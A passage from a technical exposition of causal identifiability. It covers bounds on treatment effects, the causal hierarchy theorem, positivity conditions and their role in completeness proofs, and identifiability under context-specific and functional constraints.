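This remains true when the association is very strong. In a hypothetical study that Richardson and colleagues take from Robins, 1,400 of 2,000 HIV patients choose to take the drug AZT, and 500 die in each group. The death rate is 36% with the drug and 83% without it, yet the bounds on the average effect on the risk of death are −0.7 and 0.3.

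Measuring more variables does not by itself narrow the bounds for the whole population. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026) calculates such bounds separately for patients with the same recorded characteristics, which can be informative about particular groups. But averaging the lower bounds P(x, y | z) over the groups z gives P(x, y) again, and the upper bounds likewise average to the original upper bound.

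The bounds also depend on Y having a limited range, because if Y has no limits, the data alone don't restrict the average effect at all. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows that if Y lies between two known numbers, the interval for the average effect is as wide as the distance between them.

### When X never varies

The interval for P(y | do(x)) has width 1 − P(x), so it shrinks to a point only if P(x) = 1. In that case P(y | do(x)) = P(y), whatever the graph. Suppose a hospital gave a drug to every patient and 70% recovered. Every model that fits these records implies a 70% recovery rate when everyone gets the drug. But the records include no untreated patients, so the recovery rate without the drug could be anything from 0 to 1.

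In Koopmans and Reiersøl's terms, the effect of giving the drug is identifiable in these particular structures, but not uniformly in the class of all models. This is little help in comparing the drug with no drug, since the average effect could still be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.7.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Bareinboim and colleagues study all quantities at once in the unrestricted class of models. Following Pearl, they sort the quantities a model determines into three layers.

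- Layer 1, seeing, contains the probabilities of the measured variables without intervention, such as P(y | x).
- Layer 2, doing, contains the probabilities after each possible intervention, such as P(y | do(x)). Doing nothing counts as an intervention, so Layer 2 includes Layer 1.
- Layer 3, imagining, contains joint probabilities of what would happen to the same individual under different interventions, such as the probability that a patient would recover with a treatment and not without it.

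They illustrate the difference with three models of a treatment X and recovery Y, driven by two hidden fair coins U₁ and U₂.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | U₁ | 1 if U₁ = U₂, otherwise 0 | U₁ |
| Y | U₂ | U₁, but also 1 if X=1, U₁=0 and U₂=1 | U₂ if X=1, and 1 − U₂ if X=0 |
| Probability of each combination of X and Y | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| P(Y=1) after do(X=1) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
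| Chance that a treated patient who died would have survived untreated | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Observational data cannot distinguish the three models. A randomised trial would separate model 2 from the other two, but no trial could separate model 1 from model 3. Yet if a patient took the treatment and died, model 1 implies that the patient would have died without it, while model 3 implies that the treatment caused the death.

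Relative to a given model M, a higher layer "collapses" to a lower one if every model that agrees with M on the whole lower layer also agrees with M on the whole higher layer. This is Pearl's comparison of models, with the lower layer as the data, the higher layer as the quantity, and no restriction on the class of models. But like Koopmans and Reiersøl's definition, it concerns one true model at a time.

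Suppose X is a fair coin flip and Y always copies X. In experiments, Y is then always 1 when X is set to 1 and always 0 when X is set to 0. This determines how every individual would respond to either value of X, so Layer 3 collapses to Layer 2 in this model.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues published in 2020, states that the set of models in which any layer collapses to a lower one has measure zero.

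Sets of models can be measured by representing all models that agree on Layer 3 as a single point, whose coordinates are probabilities. The size of a set is then its ordinary volume, known as Lebesgue measure, in the space of these points. If X and Y are binary and X comes first, for example, each background setting fixes the value of X, the value Y would have if X were 0, and the value Y would have if X were 1. That makes eight types of individual. Their probabilities add up to 1, so each point has seven free coordinates. The observed distribution fixes three of them and the two experiments on X fix two more, which leaves two free.

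A set of measure zero can still contain points. A line drawn on a sheet of paper has no area, so a point chosen at random on the sheet has probability zero of lying on it. Similarly, if we drew a model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of a collapse would be zero.

The proof has two parts. In the first, Layer 2 turns out never to collapse to Layer 1. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, give a short argument:

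1. For any observed distribution, there is a model in which one hidden variable determines all the measured ones, and no measured variable affects another.
2. Pick a combination of values of X and Y that has positive probability. Change the model so that, in these cases, Y would take a different value if someone set X to a different value. Nothing changes without an intervention, but at least one causal effect does.
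3. These two models agree on Layer 1 and disagree on Layer 2, so at least one of them disagrees with the true model on Layer 2.

In the coin table, we can pick X = 1 and Y = 1, which has probability 0.4. P(Y=0 | do(X=0)) is then 0.5 in the first model and 0.9 in the second. The argument also applies to the hospital that gave everyone the drug, because the observed distribution there doesn't determine the effect of withholding it.

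The second part shows that Layer 3 almost never collapses to Layer 2. Suppose nobody has taken a treatment yet, half of the patients would recover with or without it, and the other half would not recover either way. Then suppose a small share ε of all patients moves out of each group, so that ε would recover only if treated and another ε only if untreated. Both recovery rates are still one half, so no experiment can detect the change, even though the share who would recover only if treated has risen from 0 to ε.

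With two binary variables, such a shift is possible whenever all eight types have positive probability. Collapse therefore requires at least one type to have probability zero. The points where this happens form the boundary of the space, which has no volume. With more variables, the altered model must also agree with the original on every experiment on the other variables. Bareinboim and colleagues handle this by exchanging two responses with a small enough probability.

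Measure zero describes a set within a space of models, and real mechanisms need not behave like random draws from that space. An engineer may well build a device in which Y always copies X. The theorem also doesn't measure how much remains undetermined. Suppose Y copies X in 99.9% of cases, whichever value X is set to. Layer 3 no longer collapses, but the share of cases in which Y would be 1 under X = 1 and 0 under X = 0 must still lie between 0.998 and 0.999.

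### The topological version

Ibeling and Icard, who also co-authored the 2020 theorem, replace volume with a notion of smallness tied directly to what data can establish. They call a hypothesis statistically verifiable if it has tests whose chance of accepting it stays below a fixed limit at every sample size when it is false, and approaches 1 as the sample grows when it is true. Earlier work had shown that the verifiable hypotheses about a distribution correspond exactly to the open sets in a standard topology. Roughly, a verifiable hypothesis that is true of one distribution is also true of every distribution close enough to that one.

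They extend this result to experimental data and allow the researcher to run every possible experiment. They prove that the cases in which Layer 3 collapses to Layer 2 form a "meager" set, which is a countable union of sets that each miss some open part of every open region. A meager set contains no non-empty open set, so nobody could verify a collapse even if it were real. In the copying example, any finite amount of data is compatible with rare exceptions to the copying, and with those exceptions Layer 2 would no longer determine Layer 3.

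Their version also covers infinitely many variables, as in a time series, and the problem remains even when the time order of the variables is known. It also applies to particular quantities, including the share of patients who recover only because of the treatment. Outside a meager set, experiments do not determine any of these quantities.

Researchers therefore cannot verify, even by experiment, any assumption that would let them infer every Layer 3 quantity from observations and experiments. They can still refute some useful assumptions about individual responses. For example, a trial in which a treatment lowers the recovery rate would refute the assumption that the treatment never prevents a recovery. A higher recovery rate would not establish this assumption, because the treatment may still have prevented some patients from recovering.

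### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem rules out inferring all of a higher layer from a lower one without assumptions, but causal effects can still be learned. A randomised trial supplies Layer 2 data about a Layer 2 question, and an analyst who has only observations can use assumptions to exclude some of the models. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result, and the rest of their chapter is about effects that a graph makes identifiable.

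Assumptions other than a graph can also exclude models, as Koopmans's linear equations did. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) distinguishes work that restricts the causal structure from work that restricts the mechanisms. Ibeling and Icard note that strong enough assumptions about the functions or the background distribution make all these problems solvable.

But the assumption has to be relevant to the question. Yang and Bareinboim explain that a graph that encodes only independences in the observed distribution cannot support conclusions about interventions. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, one model has Z copy X and Y copy Z, with a 10% chance of error at each step. In the other, Z copies Y and X copies Z, with the same chances of error. Both models have the same observed distribution, in which X and Y are independent given Z, but P(Y=1 | do(X=1))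 is 0.82 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

### What a graph leaves free

A graph still allows a very large class of models, because the functions can have any form and a two-headed arc can stand for a single hidden binary variable or for thousands of continuous ones. Searching such a class for the largest and smallest possible effect may seem hopeless.

If the measured variables have finitely many values, a much smaller class is enough. Once the hidden variables are fixed, the equation for Y is a function from the values of Y's parents to the values of Y, and there are only finitely many such functions. With a single hidden variable U, we can group the values of U that produce the same functions. The eight types of individual above are such groups, so a hidden variable with eight values can replace any U in the graph X → Y with a hidden common cause.

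This grouping is harder if several independent hidden variables affect overlapping sets of measured ones, because the function for one variable may then depend on two hidden variables. Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, proved that finitely many values are still enough, since every model agrees on all three layers with some model that has the same graph and finite hidden variables. To find how many values a hidden variable needs, we count the possible functions from measured parents to own values for each measured variable in its c-component, then multiply these counts.

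| Graph, with all measured variables binary | Values for each hidden variable |
|---|---|
| X → Y, with a hidden cause of X and Y | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Z → X → Y, with a hidden cause of X and Y | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| The same, with another hidden cause of Z and Y | 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 |

Alexander Balke and Pearl found the 16 values for the instrument graph in 1994. Zhang and colleagues also credit Rosset, Gisin and Wolfe with a finite representation of the observed distribution for any graph, and Evans and colleagues with a finite representation for interventions in a restricted class of graphs.

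When the measured variables are discrete, this result shows that if any counterexample pair exists, there is one with finite hidden variables of the stated size. It does not make any more effects identifiable, but it gives a way to compute bounds for any graph. We treat the probabilities of the hidden values as unknowns, require the model to reproduce the observed distribution, and find the smallest and largest values of the effect. For the first graph in the table, this again gives the interval from 0.4 to 0.9. If the smallest and largest values are equal, the observed distribution allows only one value of the effect.

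In general, computing the bounds means optimising a polynomial. Zhang and colleagues note that this can take exponentially long, so they also developed a method that approximates the bounds by random sampling. The number of hidden values can be very large. For example, a binary variable with five binary parents has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible functions. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) still addresses the same problem, with finitely many values for the measured variables and no such limit on the hidden ones.

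## Observed distributions with zeros: the positivity condition

Pearl's general definition of identifiability puts no condition on the observed distribution, but his definition for causal effects requires it to be positive. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024) shows that without some condition of this kind, hardly any causal effect is identifiable from a graph.

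### A treatment that nobody received

Take the graph X → Y with no hidden common cause, and suppose X and Y are both 0 in every case. In one model Y equals X, and in another Y is 0 regardless of X. The two models produce the same data, but after do(X=1), Y is 1 in the first model and 0 in the second.

The hospital that gave every patient the drug had the same problem, though we assumed no graph in that example. In this one, the effect is undetermined even though we know the graph and it rules out confounding, because we have no observations of Y when X = 1.

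If the class contains every model with this graph, the pair shows that the effect is not identifiable. Pearl's definition for causal effects considers only models with positive P, which excludes the pair because P(X=1) = 0, so the effect is identifiable and equals P(y|x). Positivity is a condition on P, so it holds for all observationally equivalent models or for none of them. An analyst who knows P can therefore check it, but can't check an assumption such as a missing arrow this way. If positivity fails, a proof of identifiability under positivity does not apply to that distribution.

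Chen and Darwiche prove a general version for any graph in which a directed path runs from a treatment X to an outcome without passing through another treatment. The effect is not identifiable unless the assumptions imply that every value of X has positive probability. Their proof constructs two models that give one value x* probability zero and differ only in how the next variable on the path responds to x*. Each later variable on the path follows the one before it with a small chance of error. Every combination of values without x* has positive probability, so other positivity assumptions do not rule out these models.

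Without a positivity assumption, the only identifiable effects are therefore those where no treatment is an ancestor of any outcome, and these equal P(y).

Hwang, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *On Positivity Condition for Causal Inference*, argue that the effect of do(x) exists whether or not x ever occurs, because the equations determine Y for every background setting once we replace the equation for X. This fits Pearl's definition of an intervention better than the position in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, which treats the distribution after do(x) as not well defined when x has probability zero given its measured parents. In the example, the effect is 1 in one model and 0 in the other, and the only difficulty is finding out which value is correct.

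### Where a zero breaks a derivation

The most common failure is conditioning on an event that has probability zero. Suppose doctors never give a drug to patients with kidney disease, who make up 20% of the population, and kidney disease is the only common cause of treatment and recovery. The back-door formula needs the recovery rate of treated patients with kidney disease, but no such patients exist. If 70% of the other treated patients recover, we can conclude only that P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) lies between 0.56 and 0.76.

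Another failure comes from cancelling a factor that may be zero. Kivva, Etesami and Kiyavash (2023), in *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects*, discuss an effect within a subgroup that has the form

P(y | do(x), z) = A·B(y) / (A·Σ B(y′)), summed over y′

Here the data determine B but not A. The effect is identifiable when A is nonzero, because A cancels. If A is zero, the expression is 0/0 and the cancellation is invalid.

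The front-door derivation can fail less obviously when x′ and z never occur together, because one of its steps replaces P(u|x′) with P(u|x′, z). Hwang and colleagues give two models in which this happens. In terms of the smoking example, half the population carries a hidden gene that makes people smoke. Half of smokers have tar in their lungs, and non-smokers never do. People with tar get cancer if they have either the gene or a second susceptibility, and nobody else gets cancer. The second susceptibility has probability 0.2 in one model and 0.8 in the other.

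In the records, everyone with tar smokes and so carries the gene, which means that everyone with tar gets cancer. The second susceptibility never makes a difference, and the two models produce the same data. But if we made everyone smoke, half would have tar, including people without the gene, and the second susceptibility would then matter:

| | Susceptibility 0.2 | Susceptibility 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
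| Smokers with cancer, in the records | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Non-smokers with cancer, in the records | 0 | 0 |
| P(cancer) after do(smoke) | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The front-door formula needs the cancer rate among non-smokers with tar, which is undefined. Leaving that term out gives 0.25, which is too low in both models.

### Two treatments that always go together

The smoking example has a positive probability for each value of the treatment, so this is not enough for identifiability. It isn't enough with several treatments either, even if they share no hidden cause with the outcomes. Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem*, use the graph with arrows X₁ → Y₁ and X₂ → Y₂ and arcs X₁ ↔ X₂ and Y₁ ↔ Y₂. For the effect of both treatments on both outcomes, the standard methods return

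P(y₁, y₂ | do(x₁, x₂)) = P(y₁ | x₁, x₂) P(y₂ | y₁, x₁, x₂)

This is correct for every positive distribution. Now let one hidden fair coin determine both treatments, so X₁ and X₂ are always equal. In both models, Y₁ and Y₂ are also fair coins individually, but a second hidden coin makes them dependent.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which treatment affects the chance that Y₁ = Y₂ | X₂ | X₁ |
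| That chance when this treatment is 0 | 5/9 | 5/9 |
| That chance when this treatment is 1 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| Chance that Y₁ = Y₂ after do(X₁=0, X₂=1) | 4/9 | 5/9 |

As long as the treatments are equal, nobody can tell which of them matters, and the two models agree on all the data. They disagree as soon as we set the treatments to different values. (Kivva and colleagues attach 4/9 and 5/9 to the single result Y₁ = Y₂ = 0. By their equations its probability is half as large, 2/9 against 5/18, but the models still disagree.)

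If the treatments differed even once in a thousand cases, the data would include cases with X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 1, and the two models would no longer be observationally equivalent.

### Full positivity and weaker conditions

Pearl's condition, full positivity, is simple but excludes many distributions. For example, it fails for any dataset that records both a patient's age and age group, since most combinations of the two are impossible.

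*Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, by Shpitser and Pearl, doesn't assume it. The paper requires instead that

- P(x | pa) > 0, where pa stands for the values of the measured parents of X that are not themselves treatments;
- P(z) > 0 for every conditional probability P(w|z) that the derivation uses.

The 2022 paper by Kivva and colleagues mentions only the first requirement for this relaxed condition, but the smoking pair shows that both are necessary. Smoking has no measured parents in that graph, so the first requirement is only that some people smoke. Both models meet it, yet they disagree about the effect. The second requirement excludes the pair because the front-door formula conditions on non-smokers with tar.

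Shpitser and Pearl also include the first requirement in their lemma about which pairs of models prove that an effect is not identifiable. Under a literal reading of the lemma, the smoking pair would prove that the front-door effect is not identifiable, but their own algorithm identifies it. The pairs must therefore meet the second requirement as well.

Chen and Darwiche list both requirements and explain how they apply to the ID algorithm. If ID fails, the effect is not identifiable even under full positivity, so it is also unidentifiable under any weaker condition, because a weaker condition only admits more models. If ID succeeds, its answer is guaranteed to be correct only under the conditions that run used. In one of their examples, with measured variables A, B, C, X and Y, the condition is P(a, b, c, x) > 0. It leaves out the outcome Y because the formula never conditions on Y. The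 back-door and front-door formulas don't condition on Y either, so all three formulas still work if, say, nobody in some group of patients died.

To compare such conditions, Chen and Darwiche define identifiability with positivity constraints as an input, alongside the graph and the list of measured variables. The analyst can supply any set of constraints of the form P(s|z) > 0, including the empty set, and two models count as a counterexample only if both satisfy every constraint. In the back-door graph with one measured common cause Z, the constraint P(x|z) > 0 is enough to identify the effect.

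### Completeness proofs that used zeros

The counterexample pairs in a completeness proof must come from the class of models for which the algorithm's formulas are correct. Kivva and colleagues found in a 2022 paper that an influential proof did not meet this requirement.

The proof came from Sanghack Lee, Juan Correa and Elias Bareinboim, who in 2019 studied what an analyst can identify with data from several experiments, with or without the ordinary observed distribution. Their definition of identifiability didn't require positivity. Under that definition their algorithm is not sound, because it returns the formula above for the two treatments that always go together. If the definition did require positivity, their proof of completeness would fail, because its counterexample pairs contain zeros.

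Kivva and colleagues show this on one of Lee's graphs, with treatments T₁, T₂ and T₃ and an outcome R. Let U₁, U₂ and U₃ be hidden fair coins. T₁ and T₂ each consist of two bits, and ⊕ again means parity.

| Variable | Rule in both models |
|---|---|
| T₃ | U₂ ⊕ U₃ |
| T₂ | first digit T₃, second digit U₁ |
| T₁ | first digit of T₂, ⊕ U₂; second digit of T₂ |

In the first model, R is 1 if both digits of T₁ are 0 while U₃ and U₁ are both 1. In the second model, R is always 0. Without intervention, the digits of T₁ always equal U₃ and U₁, so R is always 0 in the first model too. But setting both digits of T₁ to 0 makes R equal 1 in a quarter of cases in the first model and never in the second.

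The two models do disagree on the quantity, but R = 1 has probability zero under the observed distribution, and the first digit of T₂ always equals T₃. The pair therefore violates both full positivity and Shpitser and Pearl's weaker condition on the treatments.

Shpitser and Pearl removed such zeros in the original problem, which has one observed distribution, by adding rare random reversals. That doesn't work directly here, because if T₁ sometimes had a reversed digit, R = 1 would occasionally occur in the first model without any intervention, and the two models would no longer give the same data.

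In 2023, Kivva and colleagues found the same flaw in two later results, by Lee and others in 2020 and by Correa and others in 2021, which cover effects within a subgroup. Because of the flaw, these proofs didn't establish completeness under positivity, but this doesn't mean that the algorithms give wrong answers in that setting. Kivva and colleagues also note that the earlier papers did not discuss whether their models could be modified to remove the zeros.

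### Repairing the proofs

The 2022 repair starts from a model in which every combination of measured values has positive probability, and then changes nothing except the distribution of one hidden variable, U₀. In the first model each of its d values has probability 1/d. In the second, the probabilities are p₁, …, p_d. With everything else fixed, every probability in the available data is a weighted sum of the pⱼ, and so is the causal effect. The proof therefore needs a set of changes βⱼ to the weights that

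- add up to zero;
- leave every probability in the available data unchanged;
- change the causal effect.

These are linear equations, and they have a solution if the weights in the causal effect are not a linear combination of the weights in the data and a row of ones. Kivva and colleagues then set

pⱼ = 1/d + βⱼ/(2hd), where h is the largest absolute value of any βⱼ.

Each pⱼ lies between 1/(2d) and 3/(2d), so no value of U₀ disappears, and the second model is also positive.

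We can illustrate the method with the bow pattern, X → Y with a hidden common cause. Let U₀ pick one of the eight types of individual described earlier, each with probability 1/8. Every combination of X and Y then has probability 1/4, and P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.5. Two of the types have X = 0 and Y = 0 in the data but differ in whether Y would be 1 if X were set to 1. Moving probability 1/16 from the type whose Y would stay 0 to the type whose Y would become 1 leaves the observed distribution unchanged but raises P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) to 0.5625.

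The general case uses equations under which some values of U₀, like these two types, match in all the available data but differ in the effect. This gives a new proof and a new algorithm. The algorithm splits the effect into one factor per c-component and checks, for each factor, whether at least one available distribution identifies it on its own, which is an ordinary identification problem.

The 2023 paper extends the repair to effects within a subgroup by turning each identification problem into an equivalent one without a subgroup. It again constructs positive models and proves that do-calculus is complete for identifying these effects.

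### The conditions that one derivation needs

An analyst who has a particular distribution with zeros needs to know whether a particular formula still applies. Hwang and colleagues answer this by attaching a positivity condition to each rule of do-calculus:

- Rules 1 and 2, with observations z and w after do(x), need P(z, w | do(x)) > 0.
- Rule 3, with observation w after do(x), needs P(w | do(x)) > 0.

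If all the conditions used in a derivation hold, the formula is correct for that distribution. Terms multiplied by zero need no condition. In the smoking example, the front-door formula fails for do(smoke) because it uses the cancer rate among non-smokers with tar, which is undefined. For do(not smoke), that rate is multiplied by P(tar | non-smoker) = 0, so we can ignore it. The formula then gives a cancer rate of 0, which is correct in both models.

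The napkin formula, which averages over W while holding Z at some value z, requires much less than full positivity. Hwang and colleagues show that one value of z is enough, provided it is possible at every w that occurs and sometimes occurs together with x.

In our earlier numerical example, both values of Z gave the true effect for X = 1, which was 0.6. Now suppose that Z = 1 never happens when W = 0 and the rest of the model is unchanged. Then only Z = 0 meets the condition.

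| Value of Z in the formula | Possible at every W? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 0.24/0.40 = 0.60 |
| 1, leaving out W = 0 | No | 0.33/0.50 = 0.66 |

The ID algorithm sets Z "at any values", which is harmless under full positivity. When the distribution has zeros, an analyst who picks Z = 1 and skips the empty cell gets a wrong answer, even though the distribution determines the correct one.

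Different formulas for the same effect can also need different positivity conditions. Suppose a treatment X affects Y only through Z, and a measured variable W affects both X and Y. Under full positivity, the back-door formula, which adjusts for W, and the front-door formula, which uses Z, are both correct. If treatment never occurs at one value of W, the back-door formula fails, but the front-door formula still works provided every combination of X and Z occurs, so it helps to treat W as unmeasured. If instead some value of Z never occurs at one level of X but every combination of X and W does, the back-door formula works and the front-door formula may not.

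Whether the positivity condition holds can also depend on which variable is adjusted for. Suppose Z₁ affects X, Z₂ affects Y, Z₁ and Z₂ are associated, and adjusting for either is enough to block the back-door path. Z₁ may have a value at which nobody gets the treatment, while every value of Z₂ includes some treated people. In that case, only adjustment for Z₂ works. Hwang and colleagues prove that whenever the condition holds for Z₁, it also holds for Z₂.

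They also give an algorithm that returns a formula together with a positivity condition. The condition is sufficient, but they leave open whether it is necessary, so an effect may still be unique when the condition fails.

### Continuous variables and empty cells in a sample

Hwang and colleagues restrict their results to discrete variables. If X is continuous, each value has probability zero, so P(x) > 0 never holds. Requiring a positive probability density instead, a natural substitute, does not make the effect of do(x) identifiable at every x. Suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1. In one model Y is always 0, and in another Y is 1 when X is exactly 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The two models have the same observed distribution but disagree about do(X=0.5). They agree about do(x) for every other x.

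*Notes on Forré's Notion of Conditional Independence and Causal Calculus* (2026) distinguishes identification at every point from identification up to a set of values with probability zero. An example whose density is zero over a whole region shows that the second kind does not require a strictly positive density. A positive density does not guarantee the conditions that the general rules use, because those conditions also involve the distributions after each intervention.

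Epidemiologists usually state positivity in the back-door form, where the treatment must have a non-zero probability for every combination of confounders that occurs in the population. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) distinguishes deterministic from stochastic positivity. If doctors never treat patients with a certain condition, the zero is in the population, and a larger sample cannot remove it. If they rarely treat such patients, a small sample may contain no treated ones by chance, but the effect is still identifiable.

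Surgery and anaesthesia are a practical case of the first kind, since surgical patients receive both. *Addressing an extreme positivity violation* (2025) tries to separate their effects and extends its approach to populations in which only some groups never receive a treatment. Within such a group, other measured variables may allow a different back-door or front-door formula. But to recover the effect in the whole population, the analyst must find every group with a zero, which is difficult when the records contain many variables about each patient.

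## How extra assumptions or richer data change what is identifiable

Whether an effect is identifiable can change even when the causal graph stays the same. It can depend on positivity, which the graph does not express, on how much independence analysts take a missing link to imply, on knowledge about a mechanism that arrows cannot show, and on whether the data are independent draws from one distribution.

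### Models that agree on every experiment

Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, consider a trial that randomly assigns people to smoke or to stop. X is smoking, Z is high blood pressure a month later, and Y is a heart attack within three months. Smoking may harm the heart through blood pressure (X → Z → Y) or in other ways (X → Y). Everyone complies, and the graph has no two-headed arcs. They ask how much of the harm does not go through blood pressure.

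One measure is the pure direct effect, which James Robins and Sander Greenland defined in 1992 and Pearl later renamed the natural direct effect. Let Z(0) be a person's blood pressure without smoking, and Y(1, z) the outcome if the person smokes and has blood pressure z. The pure direct effect is

E[Y(1, Z(0))] − E[Y(0)]

The natural direct effect of smoking is the average change in risk if people smoked but their blood pressure stayed where it would have been without smoking. No experiment on smoking (X), blood pressure (Z) and the outcome (Y) produces this combination, because once a person smokes, nobody can see Z(0), the blood pressure they would have had as a non-smoker.

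An independence assumption gets around this. If Y(1, z) is independent of Z(0), then

E[Y(1, Z(0))] = Σ E[Y(1, z)] P(Z(0) = z) = Σ E(Y | X=1, z) P(z | X=0), summed over z

and the trial supplies everything on the right. Pearl's equations imply this independence. In his model Z(0) depends only on the background variables in the equation for Z, and Y(1, z) only on those in the equation for Y. With no two-headed arc between Z and Y, the two sets are independent.

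A model that Robins proposed in 1986 assumes less. It requires Y(1, z) to be independent of Z(1), and Y(0, z) of Z(0), but it does not restrict how a person's outcome with smoking relates to the same person's blood pressure without it. These assumptions identify the effect of every intervention on the three variables, but not the pure direct effect.

To see why, suppose half the population has a hidden trait. Without smoking, people have high blood pressure exactly if they have the trait. Among smokers, 80% have high blood pressure, whether or not they have the trait. Non-smokers have a 0.1 risk of a heart attack. The two models below differ only in the heart attack risks for smokers with high blood pressure.

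| Risk of a heart attack | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Smoker, normal blood pressure | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Smoker, high blood pressure, no trait | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Smoker, high blood pressure, trait | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| All smokers with high blood pressure | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Smokers with the blood pressure they would have had as non-smokers | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Pure direct effect | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The trait is equally common among smokers with high and normal blood pressure, so every experiment that sets smoking, blood pressure or both gives the same result in the two models. Both models satisfy Robins's assumption, but Model F violates Pearl's because the trait affects blood pressure in non-smokers and the risk of a heart attack in smokers. Under Pearl's assumption, the formula above gives the only possible answer, 0.2, while under Robins's the trial is also consistent with 0.3.

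Robins and Richardson derive bounds for the weaker class and find that they can be quite informative, but here they are wide. E[Y(1, Z(0))] is the chance that Z(0) is normal and Y(1, normal) = 1, plus the chance that Z(0) is high and Y(1, high) = 1. These chances can be as large as 0.2 and 0.4, and both can be zero, so the pure direct effect could be anything from −0.1 to 0.5.

Critics of Pearl's class object that no experiment on X, Z and Y could reveal a mistake like assuming model E when model F is true. Pearl replied with a scenario in which the pure direct effect equals the result of a possible trial. Robins and Richardson show that this scenario implicitly adds variables to the graph. For example, suppose that cigarettes raise blood pressure only through nicotine, and that their other harm to the heart comes only from other ingredients. People who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes would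 then have the blood pressure of non-smokers and the other risks of smokers. Their heart attack rate would be 40% under model F and 30% under model E.

In the enlarged graph, the pure direct effect is identifiable from records of X, Z and Y alone, even in the weaker classes. Nicotine and the other ingredients always occur together in those records, but the effect is still identifiable because each ingredient enters only one of the two equations and no hidden cause links blood pressure to heart attacks. That last condition excludes model F. Robins and Richardson caution that for other variables the required intervention may be quite implausible.

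### Independence that holds only for some values

An arrow from U to Y means that U may affect Y, but it doesn't show whether U does so for every value of Y's other causes. Sometimes an analyst knows that U has no effect for certain values of those causes. During a power cut, for instance, whether anyone is in a room doesn't affect whether its lights are on. Santtu Tikka, Antti Hyttinen and Juha Karvanen showed in 2019 that this kind of knowledge, called context-specific independence, can make an otherwise unidentifiable effect identifiable.

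Chen and Darwiche (2025), in *On the Granularity of Causal Effect Identifiability*, illustrate it with flight delays. A measured variable A, with the values short and long, and a hidden variable U, the country of departure, both affect X and Y, and X affects Y. The effect of X on Y is not identifiable from this graph, since U is a hidden common cause. Now suppose that U has no influence on X when A is short, and none on Y when A is long. In neither group does U affect both variables, so comparing cases within each group gives the causal effect there:

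P(y | do(x)) = P(short) P(y | x, short) + P(long) P(y | x, long)

The formula also depends on A having no third value. Chen and Darwiche add one, which we can call medium, and make all three values equally likely. U is a fair coin. For short and long flights, X and Y are independent fair coins. For medium flights, X always equals U unless we intervene on X, and two models differ only in how they generate Y. In the first, Y is 0 with probability 0.99 if X equals U and 0.01 if not. In the second, Y is 0 with probability 0.99 regardless. Both models give the same observed distribution, because X and U never differ in the observed medium flights. But P(Y=0 | do(X=0)) is 0.50 in the first and 0.66 in the second.

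Chen and Darwiche prove that knowing only how many values each variable has never makes an unidentifiable causal effect identifiable, at least when each hidden variable has no causes and directly affects exactly two variables. This knowledge can help only when combined with other knowledge.

An independence that holds in only one group can also identify an effect for everybody. In another of their examples, an employee's degree is hidden and affects both job level and salary. For employees with at least ten years' experience, the company sets job levels by age alone. In the graph, only job level and degree affect salary, and degrees are equally common among experienced and less experienced employees. The salary distribution at each job level among experienced employees is therefore the causal effect of job level on salary in the whole company.

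### Variables that their parents fully determine

We may also know that a variable's parents fully determine its value. For example, Chen and Darwiche mention that a country determines its legal driving age, even if we don't know the age in each country.

Suppose that country A affects X and Y only through the driving age B, which nobody recorded, and that X affects Y. If B could vary within a country, it would be a hidden common cause of X and Y, and the effect of X would not be identifiable. One could use the coin pair again, with B as the coin. But if A determines B, everyone in the same country has the same B, so the driving age cannot cause any association between X and Y within a country. Adjusting for the country then gives the effect:

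P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(a) P(y | x, a), summed over a

We don't need to know the function that maps countries to ages. Recording the ages wouldn't help with identification either, and it would violate full positivity, so Chen and Darwiche require positivity only for the other variables.

They also prove that the assumption changes nothing if every variable of this kind has at least one hidden parent. Pearl's own models therefore gain nothing from it, since their equations involve no chance but depend on hidden background variables.

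### A definition and a test that include the assumptions

*Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects*, also by Chen and Darwiche, covers all such knowledge with one definition. The definition takes a graph G, the measured variables V, and a set 𝓜 of models that fit G and satisfy the analyst's constraints. Identifiability then has Pearl's general meaning, with 𝓜 as the model class.

To test for identifiability, the paper writes the effect as an arithmetic circuit of sums and products, whose inputs are the probabilities of each variable given its parents. For the flights, the circuit computes

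P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(a) [Σ P(u) P(y | u, x, a)]

where the outer sum is over a and the inner one over u. The test then has two steps.

1. Simplify the circuit using the constraints. When A is long, P(y | u, x, a) is the same for every u, so these inputs merge into one. The remaining sum over P(u) is 1 and disappears, which leaves P(y | x, long).
2. Look for a cut through the circuit at which every quantity can be computed from the observed distribution. When A is short, the sum over u remains, but U is independent of X there, so the sum equals P(y | x, short). The two conditional probabilities and P(a) form the cut.

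The part of the circuit above the cut is then a formula for the effect. The paper proves that an effect is identifiable if and only if some circuit for it has such a cut. This doesn't give a complete test, because no known general method finds a cut whenever one exists. If full positivity is the only constraint, a search based on c-components succeeds for every identifiable effect, as ID does. With other constraints, a failed search doesn't show whether the effect is identifiable. Chen and Darwiche note that testing identifiability under context-specific independence is NP-hard even for binary variables, so a fast and complete test is unlikely.

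### Every distribution, or only the observed one

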